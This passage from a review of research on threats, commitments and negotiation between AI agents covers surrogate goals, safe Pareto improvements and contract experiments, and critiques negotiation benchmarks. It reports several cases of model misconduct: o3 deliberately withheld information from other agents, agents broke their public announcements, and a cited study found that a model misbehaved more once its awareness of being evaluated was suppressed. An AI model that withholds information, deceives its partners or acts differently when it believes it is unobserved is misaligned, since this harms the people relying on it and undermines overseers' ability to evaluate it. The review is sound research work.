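| Alice threatens, Bob refuses and Alice backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses and Alice runs the ads | −100 | −400 |

Once Bob has refused, Alice does better by backing down than by running the ads, so Bob may doubt that she will run them. He does better by refusing if he thinks the chance that she will is below 50%. Alice can remove his doubt by committing herself, for example by signing a contract with an agency that will run the ads unless Bob leaves. If Bob still refuses, both of them lose, so committing benefits Alice on average only if the chance that he gives in is above one in three.

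Bob could commit never to give in to threats. If Alice knows about his commitment and believes it, she has no reason to threaten him. But if she has not heard of it, does not believe it or has already signed with the agency, the ads will run. Suppose Bob faces the same threat in ten towns, each from a different rival who is ready to commit. If he always gives in, he loses $2,000. If he never gives in and seven of the rivals know this, those seven leave him alone, the other three run their ads, and he loses $1,200. He saves $800, but the three rivals waste $300 between them, and nobody gains from the damage. If only four rivals knew, he would lose $2,400, more than if he always gave in. Commitments can also conflict without any threat, as Alice's and Bob's locked-in demands do in DiGiovanni's model.

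### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal can limit the damage from a carried-out threat by making an agent care about something harmless as much as it cares about the real harm. For example, if Alice might threaten to spend $100 on negative ads against Bob, Bob can tell his agent to treat her burning $100 of her own money as equally bad. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, the result is the same as if it had given in to the threat of ads. If it refuses and she burns the money, she loses $100, as she would have with the ads, but Bob loses nothing.

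This works only if the agent reacts to both threats in the same way. Suppose it gives in to the ad threat 60% of the time but to the burning threat only 30% of the time. If Alice always carries out her threats, the ad threat earns her $80 on average (0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100) and the burning threat loses her $10. She will therefore choose the ads, and the surrogate goal will have no effect. If the agent gives in more readily to the burning threat, Alice will switch to it, but Bob will have to leave the market more often than before.

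If Bob's agent reacts to both threats in exactly the same way, Alice has no reason to prefer one to the other. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the ad threat, so that Alice would favour the burning threat. But a rival who overlooked the surrogate goal would then face an agent less willing to give in, and more ads might run. They tested the version with equal reactions, partly because that version is harder to implement.

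Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off, so she has no reason to object to it. Bob also doesn't need to work out how likely she is to threaten him. But he must convince her that his agent really cares about burnt money, which may be difficult because a sensible owner would not care about it.

### How the researchers tested surrogate goals

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. In the real version, it threatens to spend a sum of money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener says it will do something irrelevant, such as spend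 the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model must answer yes or no to whether the target should give in.

In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Such a model already treats real and surrogate threats alike, so there would have been nothing to test. Other models gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote a long prompt telling the model to act rationally for its user, to ignore ineffective threats and to give in to highly effective ones, with examples of each. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and plotted how often each model gave in to the real threats. Those baseline rates are weak evidence of how readily the models give in by default, because the researchers had adjusted the prompt to produce a varied mix of answers.

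They compared four ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- Prompting: the instructions explain the idea and include examples of surrogate threats, real threats and situations with no threat.
- Fine-tuning: further training teaches the model to answer a surrogate threat as it would answer the matching real one.
- Three-step scaffolding: a program calls the model three times. The model first decides whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as the matching real threat. Finally, it responds to the rewritten text without seeing the original.
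- Three-step scaffolding with a fine-tuned translation step: the program works in the same way, but uses a model trained to do the rewriting.

Scaffolding keeps the three steps apart because a model told that the threatener will only burn money may infer that its user is in no danger, and may be less likely to give in. In the last step, the model receives only an ordinary threat, so if the first two steps work perfectly, its answer must follow the same pattern as before.

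Oesterheld and colleagues did all their fine-tuning on GPT-3.5, in April 2024. They trained the model on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In one variant, the training answers came from GPT-3.5, and in others they came from GPT-4. GPT-4 gave in at different rates from GPT-3.5, so they discarded some of its answers to match GPT-3.5's rates. For example, if GPT-3.5 gave in to a real threat in two of ten answers, they kept two GPT-4 answers that gave in for every eight that didn't. Training on GPT-3.5's own answers worked better than training on GPT-4's.

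### Measuring how closely the reactions match

Oesterheld and colleagues measure success by comparing, for each scenario, the probability that the original model gives in to the real threat with the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. They square the difference and average the squares over all scenarios. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

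They can only estimate each probability from 20 answers, and chance alone will make two identical probabilities look different. To correct for this, they subtract the expected effect of sampling error. If *x* and *y* are the two observed rates and each comes from *n* answers, the estimate for one scenario is

(*x* − *y*)² − *x*(1 − *x*)/(*n* − 1) − *y*(1 − *y*)/(*n* − 1).

Suppose the model gives in to the real threat in 12 of 20 answers and to the surrogate threat in 14 of 20. The squared difference is 0.01 and the correction is about 0.024, so the estimate is −0.014. A true squared difference can't be negative, but an estimate below zero means the gap is no larger than expected from chance. Over many scenarios, these estimates are correct on average, whereas the uncorrected squares would always make the methods look worse than they are.

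### What worked, and the side effects

Fine-tuning matched the reactions most closely, with the three-step method a close second. Simple prompting did much worse.

| Method | Match between surrogate and real threats | Reaction to real threats | Typical change when money might burn but nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Poor | Changed | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
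| Fine-tuning (GPT-3.5 only) | Closest | No clear change | About 9 points |
| Three steps, with or without fine-tuned translation | Close second | No clear change | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 extra scenarios that tested whether the surrogate goal affected other decisions. For instance, an agent with this goal should not waste its user's resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes in protest. The three-step method did best on this test because a model that finds no surrogate threat in the first step answers as usual.

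Another possible problem was that a model that had learned to react to burning money might start reacting to any threat, even a pointless one. Fine-tuning and the three-step method both avoided this, while prompting gave inconsistent results across models. Prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores.

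Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall, although it narrowly lost to fine-tuning on the main measure. That loss is hard to interpret because the paper has no clean comparison of the two methods on the same model. GPT-3.5 was the only model they fine-tuned, and it often refused to translate threats when running the three-step method, leaving usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

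More fundamentally, nobody in these tests made a threat. A model read a scenario and answered yes or no. No other agent decided whether to threaten, whether to use the real or surrogate version, or what to do after a refusal. The experiments therefore show that a developer can make a model's answers to the two kinds of threat match, but not that a surrogate goal would divert real threats. The yes-or-no format also makes matching easier. If David could respond to the rumours with a publicity campaign, the equivalent response to burning money would be unclear. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring directly how much other agents can extract from an agent with each kind of threat.

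### Agreements that improve every outcome

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and it is "safe" if this holds however the original bargaining would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties about to fight over territory who instead accept a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war.

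This is attractive because the parties don't have to agree on who would have won. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) illustrates this with two countries that dispute part of a seaway newly opened by melting ice. Each can claim that part by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both announce, they share control and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they fight and get −10 each. No single agreement can give them more than 7 in total, so they will not settle if each expects to get nearly 5.

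The two countries can still agree to change the game. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a card, and they reveal their cards together. A binding agreement then determines what they do.

| What the countries choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
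| Both send their navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

(The paper prints −5.5 for the last case, but its own formula, 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2, gives −4.)

The extra value comes from options that the countries would never choose on their own. Control of the entire seaway, including the other country's part, is worth 8 to the winner and −1 to the loser, a higher total than when they contest only the disputed part. Neither would normally claim all of it, because a country that did so alone would face international outrage. Under the agreement, both claim the entire seaway when their cards differ, and a weighted lottery decides who gets control. The country with the "navy" card wins two times in three, which gives it 5 on average and the other country 2. If both have the "navy" card, another lottery gives them an even chance of fighting or sharing control.

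A milder war shouldn't make either country more aggressive, because the loss from backing down has also shrunk. In the original game, sending the navy is the better choice only if the chance that the other country will announce is above 77%. With the cards, the threshold is exactly the same. The method assumes that players will therefore behave the same way in both versions. That is reasonable for ideal players but doubtful for language models, since the models in GT-HarmBench chose differently when the researchers added payoffs to a story or reordered the options.

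The agreement may be easier to enforce than a surrogate goal. An outsider can check what the countries do against the cards and the lottery, so a court could enforce the agreement, or a country that broke it could lose its reputation. To verify a surrogate goal, the other side needs to know how an agent makes its decisions.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the players do three more things: destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or trade with an outsider whose gains depend on the result. In their version of Chicken, each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this, since swerving always gives it more. But the players can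 agree that when only the first player's card says "dare", the second will concede and receive a payment of 3 from the first. They then get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Similar arrangements raise payoffs of 3 each to 4 each, and payoffs of −9 each to −2 each.

With an outside trader, safe improvements exist in almost every game except those where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The players create a financial contract whose value depends on the cards, then sell it to the trader. In randomly generated games, all three extensions made safe improvements more common and more valuable, and payments between players were especially effective. These results are about payoff tables and did not involve language models.

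The parties must also be willing to sign, and each might refuse for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. A program can offer to renegotiate a bad outcome but keep its original behaviour unless the other program proposes the same improvement. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player would always prefer to submit such a program.

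### Contracts that agents write for themselves

In at least one set of experiments, language models have negotiated binding agreements, though these were meant to make promises credible rather than to blunt threats. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a board game called CT-Bench for *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two players cross a four-by-four grid of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also gets two green chips for the start and goal squares. Players score 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip left over, or nothing if they don't reach it.

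In the main version of the game, players cannot trade chips directly. Instead, they promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to keep these promises. On average, the six models failed to make 32% of the promised payments, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, with up to eight turns to agree. They tried three types:

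| Type of contract | What the players could bind | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Coded tile contract | Which squares each would pay for on the other's behalf | A program moved the chips automatically, and a player without the promised chip scored zero |
| Natural-language tile contract | The same, but in the players' own words | A judge model reread the negotiation on every turn and decided what it covered |
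| Points contract | How many of the 20 points for finishing each would hand over | A program moved the points at the end |

For the coded contracts, the judge model (Qwen-3-235B) turned the negotiated terms into code, and both players had to approve the result. The players reached an agreement 86% of the time across all three types.

Coded tile contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players finished in 79% of games with a coded contract, 61% with no contract, and 46% with a natural-language contract.

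Both types of tile contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed help with four, so they still had to make further deals. Players with natural-language contracts made only half as many of these deals as players with the other type. When they turned down a deal, they usually argued that the contract already covered their needs. A binding agreement can thus prevent a better outcome if the agents overestimate how much it covers.

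On other boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. The player who needed help scored 68% more with a coded contract than without one, while the stronger player's score did not change significantly. The stronger player could have gained too. It could score 70 points alone, but if it paid for one of its partner's moves and the partner paid for two of the stronger player's moves, it would finish with 75 and the partner with 65. The agents rarely found exchanges like this. Even on these boards, 49% of coded contracts made each player pay for the same number of squares.

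Points contracts were much less equal. In 39% of cases on the same boards, only one player received points. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers were 7.4 points ahead on average under the contract terms. By the definitions above, such an offer can be a warning rather than a threat, because a player who can finish alone loses nothing by walking away.

Each model played only against a copy of itself, usually once per board for each type of contract. A contract took effect only if both players agreed to it, and the rules then guaranteed its enforcement. The experiments therefore address one of the causes of conflict that Clifton lists, the inability to commit to a settlement. They do not show what agents would do if they could bind themselves without the other player's agreement, as Alice does when she signs with the advertising agency.

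### Live threats between agents

Experiments in which one agent threatens another and both then act are rare. The most detailed is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), where GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose an action that could differ from it. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and the other side could not tell.

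Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model accommodated the other side or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. When both sides found each other's statements credible, the conflict escalated faster. In the Alice and Bob example, a credible threat makes Bob more likely to give in, but this result suggests that believing a threat is not enough to make a target yield if it would rather fight.

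The results do not show that the threats caused the escalation. Leaders may threaten each other mostly when a crisis is already getting worse, and Payne did not run the same crises with threats forbidden. Every game also produced a winner, and a model told to lead a superpower in a contest may imitate the brinkmanship in its training data. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75% of those with a deadline, so the setting mattered a great deal. With only 21 games, even large differences between models are uncertain.

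In a less violent setting, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that agents facing coercion usually identified it as such and disregarded it.

Models may also disagree about whether an announcement is binding. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six repeated games in which each agent recorded a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had already written over 90% of their departures from announcements into their private plans, so confusion is a much less likely explanation than for the broken agreements in Yao and colleagues' games. No model was consistently dishonest, since the same one could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another.

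Some models treated announcements as commitments, and others treated them as cheap talk, meaning statements that bind nobody. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. If an agent that treats announcements as cheap talk says it will never back down, a partner that takes this as binding may give way needlessly. Conversely, an agent could dismiss a sincere threat as cheap talk, and both would then suffer the harm.

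## Whether these tests measure proneness to conflict

Agents are prone to conflict if they tend to bring about costly disagreement when something better for everyone was available. The share of negotiations that end without a deal can overstate this tendency, because sometimes no deal was available. Suppose researchers run 1,000 negotiations, with limits set so that no deal is available in 300 of them, and 250 end without a deal. The failure rate is 25%, but if 200 of those failures were among the 300, the agents missed an available deal in only 50 of the other 700 negotiations, or about 7%.

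| | Deal available | No deal available | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents agreed | 650 | 100 | 750 |
| Agents did not agree | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Ending without a deal was correct in 200 negotiations and avoidable in another 50. A deal was available in 700 negotiations, so the relevant failure rate is 7.1%. In 100 of the agreements, at least one side accepted a deal it should have refused, so these agents look too eager to agree rather than too stubborn.

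Suppose someone reads the 50 transcripts and finds that in 20 of them the agents had agreed in words that the software did not recognise. That leaves 30 failures out of 700, or 4.3%. Corrections can also raise the rate. If all 250 no-deals had come from the 700 negotiations with an available deal, the true rate would have been 36%.

### Agreements that the software misses

Real experiments contain errors like these. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, negotiate in ordinary prose over how to divide two goods. Their program recorded a deal only if an agent wrote ACCEPT on a line of its own. They then audited 30 runs, three of which the program had marked as failures.

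Two of the three were real agreements. In one, an agent had stated the agreed allocation without using the required word, and in the other, an agent had written ACCEPT on the same line as the terms. In the third, an agent had made a new proposal and accepted it itself, which Albayaydh and Zhao attribute to confusion combined with a formatting mismatch. Counting only the third as a failure lowers the batch's failure rate from 10% to about 3%. An earlier batch, scored with a cruder version of the program, had a failure rate of 30%.

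Three transcripts are too few to estimate how often software misses agreements in general. The audit also covered only recorded failures, so it could only lower the failure rate. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, instead found errors that hid failures when they repeated the six-party project negotiations of Abdelnabi and colleagues. If the proposer's final package was unreadable, the original program scored the proposer's last readable one. It also lowered the proposer's threshold by 10 points, which let more packages pass.

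### Agents that are willing but unable

Researchers distinguish what an AI system can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that considering both makes performance easier to predict. Proneness to conflict is a propensity, but agents can miss a deal because they lack either the skill or the willingness to reach one.

Experiments with deadlines give direct evidence of this in negotiation. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate several issues in a job offer. Each message used up time at 150 words a minute, and the agents had no clock.

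| What the agents knew about the limit | Share of talks ending in a deal |
|---|---|
| The total time (240, 300 or 360 seconds) | 4% (12 of 300) |
| The total time, plus the seconds left at each turn | 32% (97 of 300) |
| The number of turns (between five and nine) | 98% to 100% |

The payoffs and outside options were the same throughout, so a general unwillingness to compromise cannot explain these differences. Offers were about equally generous in both timed versions, but agents were far more likely to accept one when they could see how much time was left. Messages took about 37 seconds on average, so even the shortest deadline allowed six messages, and agents limited to five turns reached a deal 99% of the time.

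Sehgal and colleagues caution that the time updates may have worked by making the deadline more noticeable, and in follow-up tests vague signs of urgency sometimes worked better than a countdown. Either way, a researcher who had seen only the 4% figure could easily have called GPT-5.1 stubborn.

Poor search is another possible cause. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran the six-party games with a simple script in place of the language models. Each scripted agent took the previous package and improved it for itself, one issue at a time in random order, until it met its own minimum. It calculated every score correctly and gave no weight to the other parties' interests. The scripted agents succeeded in 63% to 83% of runs, depending on the game. GPT-4o mini did worse in all four games where the two can be compared, succeeding in 15% to 55% of runs.

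Albayaydh and Zhao also had three agents divide five tasks, and only one of 24 runs succeeded. To succeed, all three agents had to agree on exactly the same assignment within six rounds and reply in a strict format. The researchers did not save the transcripts, so nobody can tell whether the agents refused reasonable proposals or got the format wrong.

### Taking over half of the task

Experimenters can separate inability from unwillingness by having a program do part of an agent's job. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) did this in a setting without bargaining. Ten copies of a model had tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents lost nothing by sharing a piece, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue.

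In one version, a program requested every missing piece for the agents, so an agent mainly had to answer requests. In another, the program answered every request, so an agent only had to ask for what it needed and submit its work. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the number perfect players completed.

| Model | No help | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
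|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

Without help, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did badly, but for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was poor at asking for it. OpenAI's o3 did well only when it didn't have to share. Yadav and colleagues conclude that it withheld information, and they found plans to do so in the agents' private notes.

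The results for o3-mini complicate this reading. It answered about 95% of the requests it received in the version without help, yet its score fell by two-thirds when the program made the requests. A willing agent should not do worse because others ask for everything they need. The extra requests may have overwhelmed o3-mini, so some of its apparent unwillingness may have been a failure to keep up. The method is still useful for negotiation, where a program could do the arithmetic and leave the agent only the decision to accept or refuse.

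### Agents that follow orders

Many negotiation tests tell agents to maximise their own payoff, so an agent that turns down an acceptable deal may just be following instructions. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues provide direct evidence of this from the six-party games. When they told all six agents to be greedy instead of compromising, the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B fell from 85% to 15%, which made the model look highly prone to conflict. GPT-4o mini's rate hardly changed, going from 55% to 50%.

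Researchers cannot correct for this by assuming that agents obey their prompts. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma after reading either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 cooperated more when told that they were selfish. One possible reason is that the game was presented as a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the game involved no negotiation.

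Leaving out the order does not make the test neutral either. An agent cannot negotiate without a goal, and a model trained as an assistant may treat a bare description of its client's payoffs as an instruction to maximise them.

### Wording, units and opponents

A disposition should survive changes that leave the problem the same. Han and colleagues tested this by multiplying every penalty in the Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. Measuring a price in cents rather than dollars changes nothing about which deal is better, and the best choices in this game are likewise the same at every scale. Yet all five models changed how often they cooperated:

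| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |

Grok mostly defected at the smallest scales, but its highest cooperation rate was above that of any other model. A researcher who used only one scale could have ranked it as either the least or the most cooperative of the five. The size of the scale effect depended on the language of the prompt, although the Arabic and Chinese versions also differed in wording, since they described penalties but told agents to maximise a reward.

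Even the order of the options can affect a model's choices. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 open-weight models in several classic games and found that swapping two options lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Most layout changes had much smaller effects. Changes that only re-presented the same information altered behaviour in eight of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to what the agents were told.

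Prompt wording can affect results in negotiation too. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried 16 prompt structures in one six-party game, varying whether agents had to review earlier deals, consider the others' preferences, list candidate packages and plan ahead. Across these structures, GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. A structure chosen because it suits one model can therefore make another look much worse.

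*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas detect a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds and adjust their own. In TERMS-Bench negotiations, the simulated counterpart kept conceding, so even a script that barely conceded reached most of the available deals. A researcher therefore needs to test an agent with many different partners before attributing a failure rate to it.

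### What the replication of the six-party games found

If these tests measured a stable proneness to conflict, models should rank in roughly the same order from one game to another. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues checked this for three models in the five versions of the six-party game, and compared the results with the original ones for GPT-4. Each of their figures comes from 20 runs.

| Game | GPT-4 (original study) | GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
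|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 81% | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Base game, reworded | 86% | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Game 1 | 65% | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 70% | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 86% | 55% | 0% | 80% |

Mistral Small was 25 points ahead of GPT-4o mini in the base game and 55 points behind it in game 3. With so few runs, a gap of 10 or 15 points between two models could be chance, but a fall from 80% to zero could not. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support using the benchmark to compare models' negotiating skill objectively. They ran compressed versions of the larger open models to save memory, which may have affected individual scores, but they used the same compressed version of each model in every game.

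The researchers tested two other claims from the original work, one of which was that the games are diverse and easy to adjust. The games were easy to adjust, and lowering the parties' thresholds led to more agreements, as expected. The evidence for diversity was weak. All five games concerned construction projects, and so did ten more that the researchers generated with the original prompt. Removing words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt produced other subjects, including a military budget and a conference.

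The remaining claim was that agents act greedily or destructively when told to, and that this harms the group. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues regard this as confirmed because greedy agents kept more for themselves and agents targeted by a saboteur ended up with less. But greed did not always lower the success rate. When only the environmentalists were greedy, the rate rose from 55% to 80% for GPT-4o mini and from 85% to 95% for Qwen2.5-72B. The other parties may have conceded earlier to accommodate them, though only GPT-4o mini's increase is hard to attribute to chance.

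They also found that the software caused most of the supposed leaks of secret scores. When a model left out the required answer markers, the program sent the model's private reasoning to the other parties, so a formatting mistake could look like indiscretion. The base game is also becoming too easy to separate good models, since two compressed models trained on output from DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 90% and 95% of runs.

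### Games that models have read about

Models may also have memorised answers to games other than the ultimatum game. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) makes this criticism of tests that use Chicken, Battle of the Sexes and other named games. To avoid the problem, it generates new payoff tables for every trial.

Bin Tareaf tested the problem in the ultimatum game, so the results are direct evidence about bargaining, though only in its simplest form. In the altered version, a responder who refused an offer received 40 points instead of nothing. An agent that maximizes its points would therefore refuse 37 and accept 45, while one that repeats the usual human pattern would refuse very low offers but accept 37. Each model responded to a fixed schedule of offers between 10 and 50 points, so the results did not depend on how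 generous its own proposals were.

Only one of the 12 models changed from refusing to accepting at the right point. Two moved part of the way, two moved in the wrong direction, and three had no clear threshold. Another had a threshold only in the altered game, and it was the one people usually have in the ordinary game. The model that got it right was the only one trained to reason, and all 12 could run on a single consumer graphics card, so current frontier models might do much better.

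*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues against the memorisation view. In Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, models faced unfamiliar opponents, played in clearly different styles and explained how they were adapting. Their adaptation is good evidence of some reasoning. The different styles are weaker evidence, because two models could have learned different lessons from the same literature. A model can also reason well about its opponent while relying on a remembered idea of what counts as winning.

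### An early attempt to write new conflicts at scale

One way to avoid familiar games is to put their payoffs into new stories, but the stories then have to match the payoffs. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, found this surprisingly difficult. They wanted scenarios for the dictator game, the ultimatum game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and choosing a punishment for someone who had broken an agreement. They paid people to write some and had text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, generate another 1,200.

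Asking for numerical payoffs did not work well, so the researchers broke the Prisoner's Dilemma into three conditions. Both sides had to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each side had to do better by defecting no matter what the other did, and one side's gain from defecting had to come at the other's expense. Writers had to explain why their story met each condition.

The researchers checked and edited the human-written scenarios themselves. They still rejected 34 of 80 Prisoner's Dilemmas, many of which were actually Chicken or another game. That mistake would change what a test measures, since defecting is not always the better choice in Chicken.

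Three contractors checked the model's scenarios by answering a list of questions about each. They rejected 66% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, 71% of the dictator and ultimatum games, and 26% of the punishment scenarios. Chan and colleagues then answered the same questions for a sample of 20 scenarios per game. They disagreed with the contractors' majority on at least one question in 85% of the sampled Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 30% or less of the scenarios for each of the other games. The final set of 786 scenarios contains 182 Prisoner's Dilemmas, of which 136 came from the model, so most of the scenarios behind the results for that game are doubtful.

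On this set, larger instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 more often chose equal splits, proportionate punishments and cooperation, and more often rejected stingy offers. Models without that tuning changed little with size. Telling the models that an interaction would happen only once or repeat indefinitely made no significant difference, although it should matter a great deal in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Asking the largest model to act as a game theorist made it cooperate and offer equal splits much less often. Other personas, including an altruistic one, hardly changed its choices.

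Chan and colleagues also held 36 conversations in which text-davinci-003 advised one of the parties. Its initial advice was cooperative in 29 of them, and it changed its recommendation in only 12 when the researchers argued against it. In 15 conversations it proposed something outside the listed options, often that the parties talk or negotiate. That is the response one would hope for in a dispute, but a multiple-choice test cannot record it.

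The models gave advice but took no part in the disputes, and the researchers describe the work as a snapshot of its time. The error rates from that work should not be applied to newer benchmarks such as GT-HarmBench, where a much stronger model wrote and filtered the scenarios. But a story's label still needs checking against the choices and incentives in the text.

### Low stakes and awareness of the test

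An agent that gets zero in one of these tests suffers no lasting loss. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) tested whether more persistent consequences would change behaviour. Their 540 agents drew supplies from a shared store over eight periods. Some read a description of the payoffs that had no further effect. Others had a reserve of 50 units, used up 20 each period and were removed if they ran out, so they needed to draw an average of 13.75 units per period to survive.

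After playing, the agents stated how much they would take for each level of withdrawals by the others. If the others took little, Llama 4 Maverick agents with a reserve said they would take about 12 units less than those without one, and Amazon Nova Pro agents about nine units less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers did not differ between the two groups. Between 22% and 32% of the agents with reserves ran out, depending on the model.

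Downes and colleagues concede that their game contained no real dilemma, because every agent received whatever it asked for and could not affect the others. The reserve was also only a number in the prompt. The experiment shows that some models respond to how consequences work, but it did not involve negotiation and provides no direct evidence of how real stakes would affect an agent's willingness to make a deal. Real stakes could make an agent more careful or more determined not to lose.

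There is also no direct evidence from negotiation on whether agents behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely wrote that they might be under evaluation, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The paper also cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal processing to suppress such remarks, and the model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. A negotiating agent that recognised a test might concede to seem cooperative, or hold out because it expected to be scored on toughness.

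### Why the tests are still useful

An experimenter who sets the payoffs knows what each side would have accepted, and can therefore tell whether a failure to agree was avoidable or whether the two sides were right not to agree. Outsiders rarely have this information in a real dispute.

The experimenter can also repeat a negotiation hundreds of times and change one thing, which nobody can do with a peace conference. Sehgal and colleagues discovered this way how much the form of a deadline matters, and Andric found that a private ledger helped agents agree. Researchers found most of the problems described above by repeating controlled tests.

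A failure can matter whatever its cause. If a purchasing agent misses a deal worth $10,000, its owner loses the money whether the agent was stubborn, confused or unable to keep track of time. Someone deciding whether to use that agent for that job may need to know only how often it fails under realistic conditions.

The cause matters more when someone wants to fix the problem or predict behaviour elsewhere. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of models that lacked skill, while small payments for sharing helped those that withheld information. A better clock might similarly help a purchasing agent that runs out of time, but it would not help one that prefers no deal to a modest gain.

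### A test that separates ability, instruction and disposition

A better test could start with 400 new disputes over several issues, a quarter of them with no available deal. The agents would make and accept offers through structured commands, and researchers would read every recorded failure and a sample of the agreements. Each agent would first negotiate without help, then repeat the same disputes with a program that calculated its payoffs, showed the time left and listed the packages both sides should prefer to no deal. Failures that disappeared with this help would count as failures of ability.

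The researchers would vary the instructions separately. One prompt would only describe the client's interests, another would tell the agent to maximise the client's payoff, and a third would tell it to take any deal better than none. Two imaginary models might miss the following shares of the available deals:

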